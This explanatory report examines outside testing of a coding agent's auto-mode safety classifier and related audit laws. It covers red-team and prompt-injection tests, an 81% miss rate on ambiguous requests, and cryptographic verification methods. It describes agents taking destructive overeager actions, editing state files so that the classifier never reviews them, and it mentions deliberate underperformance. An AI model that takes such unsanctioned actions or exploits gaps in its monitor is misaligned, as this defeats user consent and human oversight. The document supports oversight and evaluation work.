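Two outside firms, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, tested auto mode with Anthropic's cooperation before it became the default in August 2026. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, a paper published that April, describes itself as the first independent evaluation of the system. The three tests used different attacks on different versions, and their miss rates ranged from zero to 81%.

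### Apollo's attacks and Anthropic's repairs

Apollo Research, a British company that tests advanced AI models for dangerous behaviour, ran a two-week pilot. It inserted its own attacks into records of real coding sessions, so the classifier had to spot a dangerous action amid genuine work. According to Anthropic, the attacks covered broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, with advice on stopping them. After Anthropic changed the classifier, Apollo retested it on a second set that Anthropic had never seen.

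On this held-out set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic could see while making the changes. Only the held-out attacks show whether the changes work on other attacks, and Anthropic doesn't publish a separate miss rate for them. The published fractions allow a rough estimate. If the old version missed 120 of 1,000 held-out attacks, the new one would still miss about 60 of those, plus about 18 of the other 880, for a miss rate of about 7.8%. The improvement on unseen attacks was therefore probably almost as large as the overall improvement.

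However, the same testers wrote both sets of attacks, and attacks by a different team might have less in common with the ones Anthropic studied. Neither company says how many attacks the sets contained or whether the new version also blocked more harmless calls.

Anthropic warns readers not to treat the 7% miss rate in Apollo's test as the rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The test also provides little evidence about whether the classifier and the agent tend to make the same errors, since Apollo, not the agent, introduced the dangerous actions.

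Apollo Research published its own account, *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), in July, three weeks before Anthropic's. It lists two further kinds of test: existing benchmarks such as MonitoringBench, and a dynamic exercise that it doesn't describe in detail. It gives no miss rates for any of them. A MonitoringBench score for auto mode would have been useful for comparison, since OpenAI has published one for its own reviewer.

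Apollo's account is more informative about why the classifier's job is hard. One problem is deciding when to step in. An agent might write a risky change into a file and run or publish it an hour later. Blocking the edit could stop a lot of harmless work, but waiting until the agent runs the code leaves the classifier only a few chances to prevent damage. Apollo also asks what it means for a user to authorise an action during a task that lasts for days, which is again a question of consent.

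### A test with almost nothing left to block

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test protection against prompt injection. The firm prepared 72 scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm in real use, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. Trajectory Labs tested coding agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI, with the approval system on and off.

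| Agent | Approval system | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code, average over Anthropic's latest models | Off | 0.09% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Off | 19.03% |

The 0.09% matters more for judging Anthropic's classifier than the difference between 0% and 5.83%, which Anthropic emphasises. If that average covers the same three models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts. Practically every attack failed against the models alone, so auto mode had about two left to stop, and a classifier that allowed everything would have scored nearly as well.

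The test that Anthropic paid for offers clearer evidence that OpenAI's Auto-review stops attacks than that Anthropic's own classifier does. The percentages for Codex correspond to 137 successes in 720 attempts without Auto-review and 42 with it, a reduction of 69%. Part of this reduction may be due to the sandbox, because Codex's Full Access mode removes both the sandbox and Auto-review.

The zero also has a margin of error. When a test finds no successes in n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is roughly 3/n, which is 0.4% for 720 attempts. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each, and runs of the same scenario are unlikely to be independent. If all ten runs of a scenario always had the same result, the test would amount to 72 observations, and the limit would be about 4%.

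Anthropic published several caveats. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results, so no tested model faced an attack tailored to it, whereas a real attacker could keep adjusting an attack until it worked on the current version. Both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, so the test left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic therefore advises treating the results as a measure of the underlying model rather than of all the safeguards a product might have.

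The comparison with OpenAI was also partly out of date by the time Anthropic published the results on 7 August. Trajectory Labs used the versions available on 17 July, and OpenAI released a new Auto-review about a week before publication. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort, while the Claude models ran at "high". That difference probably didn't hurt OpenAI, since Anthropic says it chose the maximum to show the model at its best.

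The day after the announcement, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than constant approval prompts but asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. Later that month, Willison (2026) reported that security researcher Johann Rehberger claimed to have found an attack outside the commissioned set that usually got past auto mode.

Trajectory Labs' comparison also shows how to read government tests. A government institute may test a model with the developer's classifiers switched off, to find out what the model can do and how it behaves without them. Because the result describes only the model, it can't show how many dangerous actions the classifiers would have caught. To measure that, the institute would have to repeat the test with the classifiers on. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that some outside organisations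 have tested its models for cyber and biological risks both with and without safeguards. Such tests can show what the safeguards add, provided the testers publish both results.

### Ambiguous requests and an 81% miss rate

For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Zimo Ji and colleagues wrote 128 prompts to test how auto mode handles requests whose aim is clear but whose limits aren't. The prompts covered four kinds of routine work on computer systems. BestHub's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, lists these as cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old build files. The prompts varied in how precisely they named the target, how much the action could affect and how risky the setting was.

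Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4.6, carried out the tasks in auto mode and took 253 actions that changed something. Ji and colleagues compared auto mode's decision on each action with a reference answer. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous actions (95% confidence interval: 73.8% to 87.4%).

Many of those actions never reached the classifier. In 36.8% of all cases, the agent edited a file inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. BestHub gives the overall counts, and the percentages in the study's abstract make it possible to work out the rest:

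| | Dangerous, blocked | Dangerous, allowed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reviewed the action | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| File edit in the project, not reviewed | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| Total | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Of the 115 misses, 51 were actions that took a route the classifier didn't review. The classifier reviewed the other 64 and wrongly allowed them. It reviewed 91 actions that it should have blocked, so its miss rate on those was 70.3%. It also blocked 22 of 69 harmless actions (31.9%), compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's test on ordinary work.

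The unreviewed edits did the most harm in the task of deleting old build files, where auto mode missed 92.9% of dangerous actions. When the agent didn't have the command-line tool it expected, it edited the files that record a system's state, which had the same effect. Letting the user review such edits afterwards helps little if another program acts on the file immediately.

Agents may make such edits more often in a test environment without the usual tools than in a real workplace. But the gap remained in October, when *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of approval systems for coding agents, tested a much later version of Claude Code. File operations that Claude Code already allowed in the working directory still skipped the classifier.

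Ji and colleagues say that their 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two figures describe different workloads. Anthropic's figure covers overeager actions that somebody noticed in real sessions, whereas Ji and colleagues wrote deliberately ambiguous prompts and counted every dangerous action, including those the classifier never received. Excluding the unreviewed edits lowers their figure from 81% to 70.3%, and the harder cases probably account for most of the remaining difference.

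The share of dangerous actions that the classifier misses for a given programmer depends on the mix of cases. Suppose that a tenth of the dangerous actions in someone's sessions resemble those in Ji and colleagues' test, and the rest resemble those in Anthropic's. The miss rate would be 0.1 × 81% + 0.9 × 17%, or about 23%. If the mix were half and half, it would be 49%. Nobody has published the actual proportion.

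Anthropic's 17% is therefore the better starting estimate of how auto mode performs on the overreach that programmers normally notice. The 81% is more useful for finding weaknesses, such as the unreviewed edits, and for deciding whether to give an agent a vague instruction on an important system. It would also be a good baseline for later versions, because the prompts vary one kind of ambiguity at a time. For example, BestHub reports that the miss rate was 94.4% for actions on a single object and 77.6% for broader ones, which suggests that the classifier is better at catching bulk operations.

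The labels may not be fully reliable. According to BestHub, Claude Opus judged which actions were dangerous, and people checked its verdicts. Claude Opus is Anthropic's own model, so it might share the classifier's leniency about consent. That would have made the measured miss rate too low, so it can't explain a figure as high as 81%. Unusually strict labelling could explain it.

### Who designed, paid for and published the tests

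Apollo and Trajectory Labs only partly meet the engineers' requirements for technical, managerial and financial independence, and some of the facts needed to judge how fully they do aren't public.

| Test | Technical | Managerial | Financial | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo on auto mode | Partial: wrote its own attacks, but advised on the changes it then tested | Unknown: contract not public | Unknown: payer not stated | Apollo (lessons), Anthropic (rates) |
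| Trajectory Labs on auto mode | Strong: own scenarios and browser connection | Unknown: contract not public | Weak: Anthropic commissioned the test | Anthropic |
| Trajectory Labs on Auto-review | Strong: same scenarios and connection | OpenAI's competitor commissioned the comparison | OpenAI's competitor commissioned it | Anthropic |
| *Measuring the Permission Gate* | Fairly strong: own prompts, but Claude Opus helped to label | Strong: the researchers published it themselves | Apparently strong: university researchers | The researchers |

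Apollo began the pilot as an outsider looking for faults, but it had less technical independence in the second round. Anthropic had by then followed its recommendations, so Apollo was partly testing its own advice. This is an efficient way to improve a classifier, and Anthropic could not tune the classifier to the held-out attacks. But a tester who has proposed a remedy may not think of the attacks that the remedy fails to cover.

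The contracts would show most of what a reader needs to judge whether the testing was managerially independent. A reader doesn't know whether Trajectory Labs could have published its results if auto mode had done badly, or who decided to focus the test on prompt injection. No separate report by Trajectory Labs appears to be public, so readers have only the findings Anthropic chose to report, in Anthropic's words.

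The conflict of interest in the Auto-review test is the reverse of the usual one. Anthropic commissioned the test, so the testers had no reason to please OpenAI on this job, but Anthropic stood to gain from a poor result for Codex. Anthropic limited the problem by using the same scenarios for both products and disclosing that a newer Auto-review existed. The comparison between the companies still deserves less weight than the comparison of Codex with and without its reviewer, which gave Anthropic less to gain.

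Both firms also have other business interests in the industry. Trajectory Labs says in a job advertisement, *AI Red Teamer*, that it builds training environments for leading AI developers, so the companies whose products it tests are also potential customers for those environments. Apollo hopes to run further campaigns with AI developers and invites them to get in touch. It also makes Watcher, a product that monitors agents. These interests could give Apollo a reason to judge future clients leniently, but also a reason to show that developers' own monitors need supplementing.

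### What happens when the audited company pays

None of this shows that either firm softened its findings. The best experimental evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Plants there with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit, and each chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to try a different arrangement (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

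The two-year experiment covered 473 plants, half of which were randomly assigned to the new system. Each plant in that half got an auditor chosen by lot, who received a flat fee from a central fund. Each of the auditor's readings had a 20% chance of being rechecked by a technical agency on an unannounced visit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit in 29% of audits, and many of the false readings fell just below it. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

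Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this was due to the change in payment alone. Random assignment prevented plants from dismissing honest auditors, and repeat visits could expose dishonest ones. A developer that put its testing budget into a central fund but still chose the testers would copy only part of the reform.

Duflo and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and AI testing differs from the Gujarat audits. Auditors there often charged less than proper measurements would have cost, which suggests that some never took them. A small firm that tests AI systems depends more on its reputation among researchers, who might notice an invented result. Auto mode also has no legal limit to meet, so a dishonest tester would have no reason to report a score just below one. Pressure would more likely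 affect which attacks the firm tries, how it describes the results or whether anyone publishes them.

The incentive to keep a client happy carries over to AI testing. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared credit ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. The 80% reduction in Gujarat can't be used to estimate how much an AI tester's miss rates would change under a different payer. But it does show that auditors can respond strongly to how they are chosen, paid and checked, even when cheating already carries severe penalties under the rules.

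### The case for commissioned tests

Developers can reasonably reply that a tester they cooperate with can do things an outsider can't. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access agents' defences leave open, had to test auto mode's classifier inside Claude Code because Anthropic doesn't release it as a separate system. This meant getting the agent to propose each action to be judged.

*Ajar* first requested the action in the user's message, and auto mode allowed every call, presumably because it treated the message as the user's consent. *Ajar* got meaningful verdicts only after moving the request to the system prompt, which holds the developer's background instructions to the model. Even then, the agent sometimes didn't propose the action, so the classifier never received it. Auto mode's score in *Ajar* therefore rests on fewer cases than the other defences' scores. Apollo, by contrast, could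 insert a chosen attack into a session record and check whether the classifier caught it, before and after Anthropic's changes.

Outsiders can also end up testing something slightly different from the product. *Shall We Approve?* ran Anthropic's program with its built-in rules and classifier instructions, but used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna as the classifier model. This is a legitimate way to compare approval systems and can show how good the instructions are, but it doesn't give a miss rate for the classifier that Anthropic's customers normally use.

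OpenAI says it has given outside assessors deeper access to its models, including early versions and models with fewer safeguards. Several organisations have also seen the models' written reasoning, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming in a test. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct financial pressure, but assessors may still hope to be hired again.

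In return, assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. A confidentiality check is hard to avoid when testers handle unreleased models. But approval for accuracy lets the developer dispute a finding before anyone else reads it, which falls short of managerial independence as IEEE defines it. METR, Apollo, Irregular and other assessors have published reports after this review, so the terms don't prevent publication altogether. These terms cover OpenAI's pre-release model tests, and neither company has published the terms for a test of its approval classifier.

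The argument from access is much stronger for Apollo than for Trajectory Labs. Anthropic says Trajectory Labs used publicly available versions of Claude Code and Codex, so another group with enough money and skill could have run a similar test without asking Anthropic or OpenAI for access.

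## Does any law or agreement require an outsider to check the classifier?

The outside tests of auto mode and Auto-review described so far were all voluntary. The European Union, Illinois and California now have rules on outside assessment of AI, but none clearly requires anyone to measure how often an ordinary coding agent's classifier misses dangerous actions. The rules more fully cover classifiers that guard against catastrophes, such as those Anthropic trained to stop its models from helping people make weapons.

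### Europe's external evaluators

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to requiring an outside test of a classifier. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly risk that could spread widely and significantly affect the EU market. The chairs who led its drafting call it a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, in a statement on a website of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit.

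Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the Code must decide whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must always consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. If the decision depends on a safeguard, the developer must assess whether it works, including against people trying to get around it. The Code's examples of safeguards include monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs, which many safety classifiers do.

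These rules require independent external evaluators, as well as the developer's own team, to carry out evaluations. Together, the provisions suggest that an outsider should test a weapons classifier whenever the developer's case for release depends on it. But this isn't explicit in the Code, and a developer might argue that outsiders only need to test what the model can do.

Under one of two exceptions, a developer needs no external evaluator if its model is at least as safe as an earlier one that counts as a safe reference. The new model must not create a materially different risk scenario or score higher on relevant benchmarks, and it must have no known differences that would foreseeably and materially increase the risk. Differences in safeguards count, so a developer that seriously weakened its classifier shouldn't be able to use this exception. However, the developer makes the comparison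 itself.

The other exception applies if the developer searches early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint one. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Interface, a think tank, had recommended outside assessment by default, with a failed four-week search as the only exception. The Code's search exception is close to that proposal, but the Code adds an exception for similar models.

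The Code lists three qualifications for external evaluators: expertise, information security and a willingness to protect commercial secrets. None of them concerns who pays the evaluator. The Code is stronger on technical independence, because a developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an external test without the evaluator's permission. This helps prevent the developer from training the classifier on a held-out test set. The developer must also give evaluators enough time, access and computing power.

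METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate an attack on Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Few small evaluators could have paid for that much computing power themselves. But METR depended on OpenAI for both the credits and the model, and a model from the same family might overlook the same things as the one involved in the attack.

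The Code requires developers to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to a model after its release, unless the exception for similar models applies. The evaluators also get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, so they can compare the two and estimate what the safeguards add. If they follow the developer's disclosure procedure, the developer can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These terms are better for managerial independence than OpenAI's agreements with its pre-release assessors, which let OpenAI approve what the assessors publish.

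### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, requires outside audits. The law firm Skadden describes Illinois as the first state with such a requirement (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Later in July, another firm, DLA Piper (2026), knew of no other US AI law that required third-party audits.

The Act takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. They apply to companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that builds a coding agent entirely on somebody else's model doesn't need an audit, whatever classifier it adds.

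Each covered company must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework describes how the company assesses catastrophic risks, applies safeguards, and uses third parties to judge whether those safeguards work. The company must also hire an outsider every year to audit its compliance with these duties. California and New York already required developers to write similar plans, but the law firm Akerman points out that neither state had a clear way to verify that developers followed their plans.

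Under the Act, a catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft.

The company and its auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the company chooses and pays the auditor. It must provide all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, although it can forbid the auditor to copy them or take notes.

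Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which should include the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it. The company can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes what kind of information it removed and why, so a reader could learn that an auditor examined a classifier but not learn the classifier's miss rate. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

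### California's voluntary verifiers

SB 813, one of two laws California enacted on 9 September 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems and models (signed text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers don't have to hire one. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary and flexible framework.

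The agency must consider whether the assessed company controls the verifier and whether the verifier depends on the company for operations or management. This is close to the engineers' definition of managerial independence. The company may pay the verifier at market rates, but the fee can't depend on the findings. Each verifier must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding. The law doesn't require verifiers to publish the results of individual assessments.

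A developer may still want an assessment in case somebody sues. Under SB 813, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm, but it doesn't decide the case. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes an earlier version that would have given developers immunity from civil claims over harm caused by a certified model. That immunity would have been a much stronger reason to seek certification, but it would also have made a verifier's mistake far worse for the people harmed. Legislators also dropped a later plan, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had analysed, for a state commission with both minimum and advanced safety standards.

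The other law, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may conduct "covered" AI audits, which examine the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor may not have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although a reasonable fee doesn't count. It can't assign anyone who held a responsible job in the audited area at the company within the past 12 months. People also can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it.

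AB 1405 also forbids auditors from evaluating controls that they materially designed. Apollo's second round of tests would be a borderline case, because Apollo had by then advised Anthropic on the classifier, which isn't quite the same as designing it. The rule probably wouldn't apply to those tests, since Anthropic didn't need them in order to comply with a state law. The auditor must describe the limitations of its work in a report to the audited company, but nobody has to publish that report.

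### The accord and the embedded evaluators

Developers also made voluntary commitments in September 2026. The White House accord provides for an external auditor, and Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed third-party evaluators in their companies. Breaking a voluntary commitment carries no penalty of its own, unlike missing an audit in Illinois.

In these pledges, "embedded" means outsiders working inside the company, not the developer's own staff as in the National Academies' embedded form. If the evaluators keep their own managers and budget, the arrangement will resemble IEEE's integrated form, with the same gain in speed and the same risk to technical independence. The pledges will help outsiders judge a classifier only if the evaluators can test it and publish their findings.

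### Which rules would cover a coding agent's classifier?

The classifier that should block the deletion of a team's remote branches guards against a harm far below the thresholds in Europe and Illinois. The harm that a weapons classifier guards against much more clearly meets them.

| Rule | Classifier for overeager coding actions | Classifier that blocks help with weapons |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Covered only if the developer relies on it to make a systemic risk acceptable | An outside test is likely, unless an exception applies |
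| Illinois SB 315 | Covered only if the developer's framework relies on it | An auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework |
| California SB 813 | A verifier could assess it, but nobody has to hire one | Same |
| California AB 1405 | No audit required | No audit required, but independence rules apply to a covered audit |

The first column isn't a simple "no" because a coding agent could attack another company's servers, and a classifier that checks its commands might be one of the safeguards against that. In auto mode, a classifier makes many decisions that a person would otherwise make, so a sufficiently damaging attack could meet Illinois's condition that the model acted without meaningful human oversight.

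Whether an outsider examines the classifier then depends largely on the developer. A developer that names the classifier in its Illinois framework gives the auditor another promise to check, so it has some reason to leave the classifier out. It can also have a good reason to do so. For example, it would be odd for OpenAI to rely on Auto-review to prevent loss of control, since Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming.

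The EU's Code applies to models, whereas auto mode is part of a product built around a model. But the Code tells developers to consider the surrounding software, because it can affect how well safeguards work.

### Auditing a policy and testing a classifier

An audit of whether a company follows its own safety policy can't replace a test of the classifier's miss rate. Suppose a developer promises in its policy to test its weapons classifier every three months and keep the miss rate below 5%. The auditor finds four test reports, each with a miss rate of 3%, and concludes that the developer kept its promise. An outside laboratory then writes 400 new attacks, and the classifier misses 80 of them, or 20%. Both could be right, because the developer may have tested only on easier attacks.

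With access to internal records, an auditor might still learn things that the laboratory can't, such as who labelled the developer's test cases, how many versions it tried before publishing a score, and whether it left out unfavourable results. Illinois also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An inflated score for a weapons classifier could break that rule, but one for preventing branch deletions wouldn't, although other laws might apply.

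### Flexible or mandatory rules?

Supporters of flexible rules can argue that nobody yet knows how to do these audits well. Citizen Portal reported that a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405 as premature because AI auditing lacked objective standards. She warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage inconsistent audits and breed distrust. The objection is serious for coding agents, because labellers may disagree about what a user consented to. If a law fixed one set of test cases now, developers could tune their classifiers to it, and the scores would soon mean little. SB 813 instead has the agency consult competing developers and safety experts and revise its criteria as the field changes.

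When testing is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to commission a test. Waiting for better auditors may not produce them, and interface argues that a default requirement would give new evaluation organisations the certainty they need to enter the market. In Illinois, the bill's house sponsor, Daniel Didech, said that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the audits, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications and the audit's contents after Anthropic and others raised concerns.

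But compulsory audits can still be dishonest, like those that gave false passes in Gujarat. Illinois has banned fees that depend on the result, but it lets the audited company choose its auditor, as Gujarat's old system did.

A discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that large developers hire for audits, according to DLA Piper. Licensing would give auditors a reason to be careful that doesn't come from their client. If enacted, the draft could also affect Illinois, which lets developers comply with its law by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, provided the federal law requires comparable independent audits.

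The case for compulsory outside testing is stronger for classifiers that guard against mass deaths, and a law could require the testing while allowing the methods to change. California's voluntary approach is easier to defend for ordinary coding agents, because a single mistake usually does much less harm and the standards for judging consent are less settled.

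## What would the public need in order to check the claims?

A developer that calls its classifier safe is making at least five claims. An outsider might have good evidence for one of them and none for the others.

| Claim | Evidence an outsider would need | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier exists and reviews the stated actions | The rules that decide which actions reach it, and a trial with every kind of action | The developer for the rules; anyone with an account for much of the trial |
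| It ran on a particular action | A record of that action and the verdict, which the developer couldn't have faked | The developer's servers, backed by special hardware or a mathematical proof |
| It is the version that somebody tested | The same fingerprint of the model and rules in the test report and in live use | The developer and the tester together |
| It misses less than a stated share of a defined set of dangerous actions | Verdicts on enough labelled cases that the developer hasn't seen | An outside tester |
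| The developer reported all the results | A list of planned tests that predates the results, and the company's internal records | A public register, and an auditor with access to the company |

Outsiders can test much of the claim about coverage by having an agent propose different kinds of action and watching which ones trigger a review. Ji and colleagues found auto mode's unreviewed file edits in much this way. The method works less well when the server reviews actions within the requests that run the agent, because the user's computer then sends no separate review request to watch for.

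A developer can use published hashes, signed logs, hardware attestation or zero-knowledge proofs to show which program ran on an action. None of these techniques measures how well the classifier judges actions, which can only be done with test cases.

### Hashes and signed logs

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash, that identifies the file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. With very little effort, a developer could hash the classifier's weights, fixed instructions and rules, and publish the result with each release.

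The published hash commits the developer to one version without revealing it. If a tester with access to the files computes the same hash, readers know which version the tester's score belongs to. If the published hash later changes, they know the score describes an older version. But outsiders can't compute the hash of weights they don't have, and a hash on a website doesn't show which files the server loads. To keep a short rules file secret, the developer also has to add random characters before hashing it, or someone could guess the text and use the hash to confirm the guess.

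A signed log would link each action to the version of the classifier that reviewed it. For each tool call the classifier reviewed, the server would record the verdict, the time, the version's hash and a hash of the classifier's input, then sign the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key could check that the record came from the developer and that nobody had altered it since. If the developer also entered its records in a public log that allows additions but no deletions, it couldn't quietly remove one later.

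Users could compare these records with the agent's transcript on their own computer. Any command that ran without a record must have skipped the classifier, so gaps in coverage would be much easier to find.

However, the developer can sign a false record as easily as a true one. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for checking the output of commercial models, calls a signed receipt "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by the technology company noze, makes a similar point about cloud service logs, which can show that somebody called a model but not which weights produced the response.

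An auditor with access to the weights could catch false records by rerunning a random selection of them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design for monitoring AI computing, recommends sampling from records that the operator has already committed to, because this keeps the amount of checking low. If 1% of the records were false, a random sample of 299 would include at least one of them with 95% probability. The developer would have to publish the records before learning which ones the auditor would pick. The auditor would also need to know how often the classifier gives different verdicts on the same input, to avoid mistaking ordinary variation for cheating.

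### Hardware attestation

With hardware attestation, the user relies on a hardware maker or cloud provider instead of the developer. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a machine whose memory even the machine's operator can't normally read or change. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, applied this to guardrails, a broader term for safety classifiers and similar checks. Their system works as follows:

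1. The developer publishes the code of a wrapper program, which contains the guardrail and controls everything that goes into and out of the agent.
2. The developer starts the wrapper in the isolated environment, and the platform records a hash of its code.
3. The developer loads its private agent into the wrapper.
4. When the agent answers a user, the platform signs a document containing the code's hash and a hash of the user's input and the agent's answer.
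5. The user computes both hashes independently and checks the signature with the platform's public key.

Jin and colleagues tried to fool the check by changing the guardrail's code, the signed document or the agent's answer. It caught all 210 attempts. Running the guardrail and the agent in isolation took 25% to 38% longer than running them normally. Each signed document took about a tenth of a second to produce and five milliseconds to check. The machine used for isolation cost 18.5 times as much to rent as the normal one, but both were small, so the difference was only about 18 cents an hour.

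This experiment's guardrail for harmful content was the open model Llama Guard 3, which the wrapper reached through an outside service. The signed document therefore showed that the wrapper called the service, but not which weights the service used. To prove which version of a classifier it uses, a developer would have to run the model itself on protected hardware.

Llama Guard 3 also recognised only 54% of the unsafe messages in the test. For each of the 46% it missed, users could still have received a valid proof that the guardrail ran. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise such a proof as proof of safety. They add that a dishonest developer could study the published guardrail and work out how to get its own agent past it.

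Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their classifiers secret, so the public would need a way to check their claims that doesn't require publishing the weights. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method for testing language models. The model's owner sends encrypted weights into an isolated environment, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and cases. Neither can read the other's files. The environment runs the test, and the hardware signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, code and cases. The statement goes into a public log.

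Later, when a user sends the model a prompt, another isolated environment checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log and stops if it doesn't. The user gets the answer with signed evidence of the model's test result. For a safety classifier, this evidence would show that the classifier ran on the action, that it was the tested version, and what it scored.

The prototype was far from a commercial service. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary processors, because their isolated environment had no GPUs (the chips that usually run language models). Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on an unprotected processor and 12 cents on a GPU. Running the model with protection cost 2.2 times as much as running it on the same kind of processor without protection, and about 48 times as much as using a GPU. Schnabl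 and colleagues expected hardware that can protect GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times.

Later measurements on protected GPUs are better, but they vary. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that Nvidia's H100 processed 4% to 8% less text in a given time. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that users waited 21% to 30% longer for answers. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that the loss on Nvidia's newer B200 was only 1% to 3% with carefully configured software, but 30% to 40% with standard software. They work for the company Confidential.ai, and they didn't measure the time needed for attestation.

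It's unclear where in this range a safety classifier would fall. It reads a long transcript and may return a single word. Asad and Grunseid got their best results on tasks with long outputs and traced some of the highest losses to long inputs with short outputs. But Chrapek and colleagues found that the loss shrank as inputs grew.

Attestation also assumes that nobody has broken the hardware. noze points out that Nvidia says its H100 protection does not cover "sophisticated physical attacks". This matters more when the developer runs its own data centre, because the party being checked then has physical access to the machines. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several makers, so that readers can choose which one to trust, but a fault in any one maker's hardware could leak the weights or the test cases.

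### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof of a model's output requires no trust in hardware. The developer commits to the weights by publishing something like a hash. It also rewrites the model as an exact calculation in whole numbers, because ordinary models use rounded decimals and can give slightly different results on different machines. After each run, a program produces a proof that the committed weights turn the given input into the reported output. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights. If the proof reveals nothing else about the weights, it is called a zero-knowledge proof.

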